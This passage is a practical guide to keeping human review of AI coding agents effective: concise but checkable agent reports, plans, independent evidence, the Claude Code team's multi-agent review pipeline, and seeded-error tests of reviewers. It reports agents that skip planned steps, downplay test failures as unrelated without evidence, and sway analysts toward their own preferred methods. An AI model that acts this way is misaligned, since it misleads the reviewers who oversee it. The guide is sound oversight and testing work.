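Svihla keeps his rules for brevity in a file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. He estimates that they get him about 70% of the way to the brevity he wants. One rule forbids Claude to end with a paragraph about "one thing I didn't do". Claude should instead mention each limitation that matters in a single clause where it is relevant, and leave out the rest. The rule is understandable from someone who was getting a caveat at the end of every reply, but it lets the agent decide which limitations matter, and it removes the paragraph that a reviewer usually wants most.

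The sample below is a custom output style for Claude Code. It tells the agent what to include and sets no word limit. It is untested, so a team should try it on a few old tasks and check that the code is as good as before.

```
---
name: Short but checkable
keep-coding-instructions: true
---
Before the first edit, say in one sentence how you understand
the request, and name the files you expect to change.

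While working, write only when you find a problem or change
the plan.

Start the final report with the result. Then list:
- every check you ran, with its command and result, including
  skipped tests
- anything you could not find, run or finish
- anything you assumed because the request did not settle it
- every file you changed, and any change to data or settings

Give errors, security warnings and requests to confirm a
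destructive action in full. Leave out lead-ins, recaps and
praise for the work. Never drop an item from the list to make
the report shorter.
```

The third line is easy to miss. According to Anthropic, a custom style without it can remove Claude Code's built-in instructions for software work, including those on limiting and verifying changes. A developer who only wanted shorter messages could end up with a less careful agent. Subagents need the relevant lines in their own instructions.

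### One long message made short

Suppose the agent in the second discount-code run had run every test and reported everything it found, but at length. This invented message has 174 words:

> Checkout now rejects expired discount codes from midnight in the customer's own time zone, which is fairer to customers abroad. If a customer has no time zone on file, it uses the shop's. The coupon logic is in `checkout/coupons.py`. I looked for `legacy_codes.csv`, as you asked, but it doesn't seem to be in the project. I re-enabled the three discount tests in `tests/test_discounts.py`, and they pass. I also ran `pytest` on the whole project, with 213 passes and 2 failures. The failures are in the invoice tests and look unrelated. I didn't touch the database.

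The short version has 73:

> Checkout now rejects expired codes from midnight in the customer's time zone, or the shop's if the customer has none on file. Two things need your attention: I haven't checked the old codes because `legacy_codes.csv` isn't in the project, and `pytest` gave 213 passes and 2 failures, both in the invoice tests. I changed `checkout/coupons.py` and re-enabled the three discount tests in `tests/test_discounts.py`, which pass. I didn't change the database.

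The short version saves about 25 seconds of reading, which is hardly worth the effort for one message. Its main advantage is that it puts the missing file and the failed tests right after the result. The long version has only a brief mention of them and ends with the claim that everything works.

The rewrite keeps every fact that a reviewer could check, including the assumption about customers with no time zone. It drops the agent's opinion that the two failures "look unrelated", because the agent gave no evidence for it and a busy reader might take it as a reason not to investigate the failures.

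## Planning the work and testing whether reviewers still catch errors

Shorter messages from an agent are quicker to read, but someone still has to check the same amount of work. A developer can make checking easier by deciding, before the run starts, how much the agent does at once, what counts as done and what proof it must return. The team can then test whether its reviewers catch errors.

### Splitting the task

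The best place to split a task is where someone could check one part without the others. Suppose the online shop wants a loyalty scheme that gives customers a point for every pound they spend. The three parts are the rule that turns an order into points, a one-off job that credits existing customers for past orders, and the account page that shows the balance.

The reviewer can work out the points for a few orders by hand, compare the job's totals with the shop's accounts, and look at the page. If the developer had split the work by type of file, with all the database changes first and all the tests last, nobody could have told whether the first part was right until the last part arrived.

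Splitting the work into parts can hide faults in how the parts fit together. The rule for awarding points might give 9 points for a £9.99 order while the page showing the balance rounds it up to 10, and each part could pass its own check. Someone still has to place an order at the end and check the balance.

### Agreeing on a plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes what it will do before it edits anything. Boris Cherny starts 80% of his tasks this way, according to Fin's *What we're learning from engineers getting the most from Claude Code*. He discusses the plan over several turns and then accepts all the edits automatically. Users seem to read plans, since they reject 39% of them. But agents drop about a quarter of the steps they plan, so the reviewer still has to compare the result with the plan.

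A written plan also records what the code is for. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of practitioners' online comments, reports a common complaint that reviewers of AI-written code have to work out what it is meant to do before they can check it.

This invented plan covers the second part of the loyalty scheme:

```
Points for past orders

Requirements
1. Every customer with a completed order gets points.
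2. Refunded orders earn nothing.
3. Running the job twice gives the same balances as running it once.
4. The orders table does not change.

Assumptions (the request does not settle these)
- Orders count however old they are.
- Delivery charges earn no points.

Evidence to return
- Customers, orders and points, totalled by year
- The working for ten customers the reviewer picks
- The balances after a second run
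```

The assumptions deserve the most attention because the shop's owner might disagree with either one and can say so in seconds. After the run, each would be a single condition in a database query.

A plan can also include rules for the whole project. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives the example of a web application in which all database access must go through one module. An agent is asked to speed up the product catalogue, and it does so by querying the database directly from another part of the code. The tests pass and the catalogue gets faster, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rule sees nothing wrong with the diff. The paper proposes giving the agent such rules in advance and flagging any step that conflicts with them, but it reports no test with users.

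### Making up your mind first

A list of assumptions helps less if the reviewer simply adopts the agent's view. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work through a data problem with Claude Code. At four points, the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods. A coin flip decided which method the agent would favour each time, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

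KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, adds that in 77% of the decisions the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. Participants who already held the opposite view switched 60% of the time, so forming a view first only partly protects against being swayed by the agent.

Both methods were defensible, so the trial measured influence, not missed errors. The researchers had also told the agent to take sides. But an agent without that instruction picked the same options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent probably has consistent preferences too.

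A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such steps with 199 people making decisions with an AI's help. The steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did but didn't eliminate it.

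People tended to like and trust a design less if it helped them perform better. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more than others, so the reviewers who most need the method may benefit from it least.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that code reviewers could give their own answer before seeing the agent's, name the failure they expect before seeing the test results, or support their approval of a risky change with evidence. It also warns against adding such a step while keeping an impossible deadline, because reviewers may have less time to think about the most serious cases.

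For the loyalty scheme, the developer could write down which past orders should count before opening the plan. If that takes two minutes, doing it for 30 plans a day would take an hour, so it makes sense to do it only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Evidence that suits the task

Wang and colleagues argue that a diff or a set of tests is often the wrong thing to give a reviewer. They would have the agent show a web page as a picture, and describe a data pipeline in a short file that explains, for example, how it handled missing values. They also point out that tests the agent writes aren't independent evidence for its code, since the reviewer must also check whether the tests match the request.

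Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test, which could work like this in the shop:

- An end-to-end test uses the feature as a customer would. It places an order, opens the account page and checks the balance. If it fails, it can return a screenshot of the step that broke.
- A property test starts from a statement that must always hold, such as "an order followed by a full refund leaves the balance where it was". A library then generates thousands of inputs to try to break it.
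- A differential test runs the old and new code on the same inputs. If the agent rewrites the price calculation, last month's orders go through both versions, and every difference needs an explanation.

Property and differential tests partly address the objection about independence, because the inputs can come from a random generator or real orders instead of the agent. Somebody still has to choose the property, and it is safer if the reviewer does.

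| Part of the scheme | Evidence to ask for | What the reviewer does | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points rule | A property test and five worked examples | Recalculates one example by hand | A purchase type that nobody thought of |
| Past orders | Totals by year and ten customers' balances | Picks the customers and compares the totals with the accounts | A customer with two accounts |
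| Account page | Screenshots with 0, 1 and 12,000 points | Looks at the layout and the numbers | A wrong balance that looks plausible |

Most of these proposals have little direct evidence behind them.

| Proposal | Tested or argued? |
|---|---|
| Splitting the task | Argued, with support from developers' interviews |
| Extra checks at milestones | Tested on tasks without code, where they saved time |
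| Listing requirements and assumptions in a plan | Argued. A similar list, shown after the run, did not raise the catch rate in a test with 12 people |
| Evidence shaped to the task | Argued by Wang and colleagues |
| A separate AI grader with a rubric | Tested by Anthropic on making structured files, where task success rose by up to 10 points. This measures the agent's work, not the reviewer's |
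| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Tested with 199 people, but not on code |

### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and the team has handed most of the reading to machines. As recently as March, when Anthropic released the review tool described in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), approving a change was still a person's decision. By October, some changes needed no human approval at all. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe the process:

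1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's conversation, reads the diff.
2. On every pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and those that survive go to the author in order of severity. A separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
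3. A classifier estimates the risk and asks for zero, one or two human approvals. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. The checks run again on the latest version of the project just before the merge.
5. Anthropic's staff use the new feature first, and other users get it gradually. The team can switch it off or reverse the change.

The team aims for most pull requests to involve no more than one person, who can be the author, without increasing reversals or incidents. It also tracks human approvals, human comments and how long each change waits for a person.

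From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reversed fell by more than 40%. An exact doubling and an exact 40% fall would mean 20% more total reversals (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The lower share is still a good sign, but the process may not be the cause. The models could have improved over those months, or the changes could have become smaller. The share also leaves out faults that nobody found or that the team handled without a reversal.

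paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, so they may all have the same blind spots. The vote can't fix this because it only filters findings, and a bug that no agent notices never reaches it.

This developer's logs contain 51 reviews in which another company's model checked a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund counted twice. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

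As paddo acknowledges, these figures are rough. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also decided which findings were valid. More importantly, paddo didn't compare the results with a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs. Paddo's repeated tests on old changes are better evidence. On one of those changes, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. A second model is worth trying on risky changes, as long as something checks its findings.

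Another objection is that people stop understanding the system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. That was probably true of many large projects before agents. But Osmani, Lunt and Wang themselves name shared understanding as one of the two purposes of review, and a low reversal rate doesn't measure that understanding.

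Automated review can also go on too long. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight, and the AI reviewer now stops after three and sends the change back for the author to rethink. The team turns every past incident into a test case for the AI reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it scores better on those tests. A team can test its human reviewers in much the same way.

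### Limiting the review load

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that agents there spend more time waiting for people than working. He also points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A change that nobody reads properly can do much more harm than an idle agent.

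A team can use its available reading time to limit how much code it sends to reviewers. Suppose five reviewers can each spend 90 minutes a day reading carefully. At 400 lines an hour, they can read 3,000 lines a day between them. If the agents produce 5,000 lines a day that need human review, 2,000 will wait or be skimmed. The team can start fewer agent runs or require human review for fewer changes.

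The second choice needs a rule that people can apply quickly. At the software consultancy Atomic Object, a person always reviews changes to data models and to the interfaces between programs, according to *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*. The author decides whether other significant changes need a human review, which leaves a lot to someone who may be in a hurry. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a stricter option, a file in the project that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve.

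It also helps to cap the queue. If ten changes are already waiting for a person, nobody starts another run that will need one.

### Signs that are easy to count

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers often worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They had useful strategies for the other serious problems with AI review, but none for this one. A team can at least find out how bad the problem is, though the numbers it already collects won't show this.

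As with permission prompts, a high approval rate is weak evidence about how carefully people check. In this invented example, three teams each review 100 changes and never reject a good one.

| | Faulty changes | Catch rate | Approved | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 12 | 100% | 88 | 0 |
| Team B | 20 | 60% | 88 | 8 |
| Team C | 40 | 30% | 88 | 28 |

All three approve 88% of changes, and their results could hardly be more different.

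The time a reviewer spends with the page open can help identify reviews that were too quick. Somebody who approves 380 lines after two minutes can't have read them carefully. But an hour with the page open proves little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

### Seeded errors and the airport precedent

A seeded error is a fault that someone plants to see whether reviewers find it. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session.

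Airports test baggage screeners with a similar method, called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener whether they caught it, so nobody searches the bag for a fake threat.

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough, and using a large, representative library of threats. Some threats are much harder to see than others, so a screener who happens to get easy ones will look better than a colleague who gets hard ones.

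Seeded faults may also help reviewers catch real ones. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. They used a laboratory search task, and the effect may be weaker for code, where each fault looks different.

Past incidents are a better source of planted errors for a code review test than invented typos. The planted errors should include silent faults that pass the code's tests, and they should be rare so that reviewers aren't unusually alert.

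The team also has to decide when to add the seeded errors. Suppose it adds 20 before the automated review, which catches 14, and people then catch 2 of the remaining 6. The whole process has caught 80% of the errors, but the people have caught only 33% of those that reached them. To measure the people alone, the team should add the errors after the automated review.

The test should also count the good changes that reviewers send back, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. Wang and colleagues propose a single measure, how often a person's verdicts are correct. This can mislead when faults are rare. If one change in 20 is faulty, someone who approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches no faults.

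### What 20 seeds can show

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%. The true rate could be quite different, because 20 is a small sample. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval is Wilson's formula, where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors (*p* = 0.6, *n* = 20), the interval runs from 39% to 78%. The team can rule out that its reviewers catch nearly every error, but can't tell whether they catch two in five or three in four. Seeding more errors narrows the interval slowly.

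| Seeds | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

Small tests are even worse at showing change. If the team shortens its agents' reports and reviewers then catch 15 of 20 new seeded errors, the catch rate has risen 15 points, from 60% to 75%. The approximate 95% interval runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 44, so the shorter reports may have had no effect. Catching 18 of 20 would be more convincing, with an interval from a rise of 5 points to a rise of 55.

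The team would need about 150 seeds before the change and another 150 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 60% to 75%. At two seeds a week, each set would take almost a year and a half. Most teams can therefore use seeding to tell whether review is working badly, but not to compare two similar report formats. The intervals assume the results are independent. If one tired reviewer handled half the seeds, the real uncertainty is larger.

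### Removing the seeds and telling staff

A seed that reaches customers is a real fault, so the team needs safeguards that work even if the reviewer approves the change:

1. Put the seeded change on a separate branch that never goes live. Keep the list of seeds where neither reviewers nor agents can read it.
2. Make the merge step refuse every change on the list, whoever has approved it. Try this with a harmless change first.
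3. Reveal the seed as soon as the reviewer decides, and close the pull request. If nobody has reviewed it within a day, close it anyway.
4. Send the clean version through ordinary review.
5. Search the main code for the seeded lines, then delete the branch so that no agent copies them later.

Seeded errors don't belong in live data or in commands that could run. To test a permission prompt, the team can change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did.

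Reviewers should know in advance that the team uses seeds, what it records and who sees the results, but they don't need to know when a seed is coming. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel project without telling its reviewers. This emerged in 2021, and a leading maintainer later banned the university from contributing. A team that tests colleagues in secret risks a similar loss of trust, and employment law may require consultation first.

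Telling reviewers about the seeded errors may make them more careful, which is welcome, but they will then probably do a little better than in ordinary review. The results should stay at team level. If a person catches two of four seeded errors, the confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 15% to 85%, which is too wide to be of any use in judging their work.

### When the catch rate is low

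If reviewers miss 8 of 20 seeds, the first step is to ask about each miss straight after the reveal, while they still remember what they did. The answers will mostly fit the three factors in the model at the start of this reference:

| What happened | Misses, in an invented example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer never opened the faulty part | 5 | Start fewer runs, split changes and put risky code first |
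| They read it and didn't notice | 2 | Ask for better evidence, or bring in someone who knows that code |
| They had a doubt and approved anyway | 1 | Relax the deadline and make it easy to send work back |

In this example, training reviewers to read more carefully would address two misses at most. Most of the misses happened because reviewers never got to the code.

Until reviewers catch more of the errors planted to test them, the team shouldn't rely on their approval for anything it can't undo. It can remove the agent's access to live data, add an automated test for each kind of error that reviewers missed, and require a second reviewer for code that handles money or passwords. After making a change, the team needs to plant new errors, because reviewers will remember the old ones.
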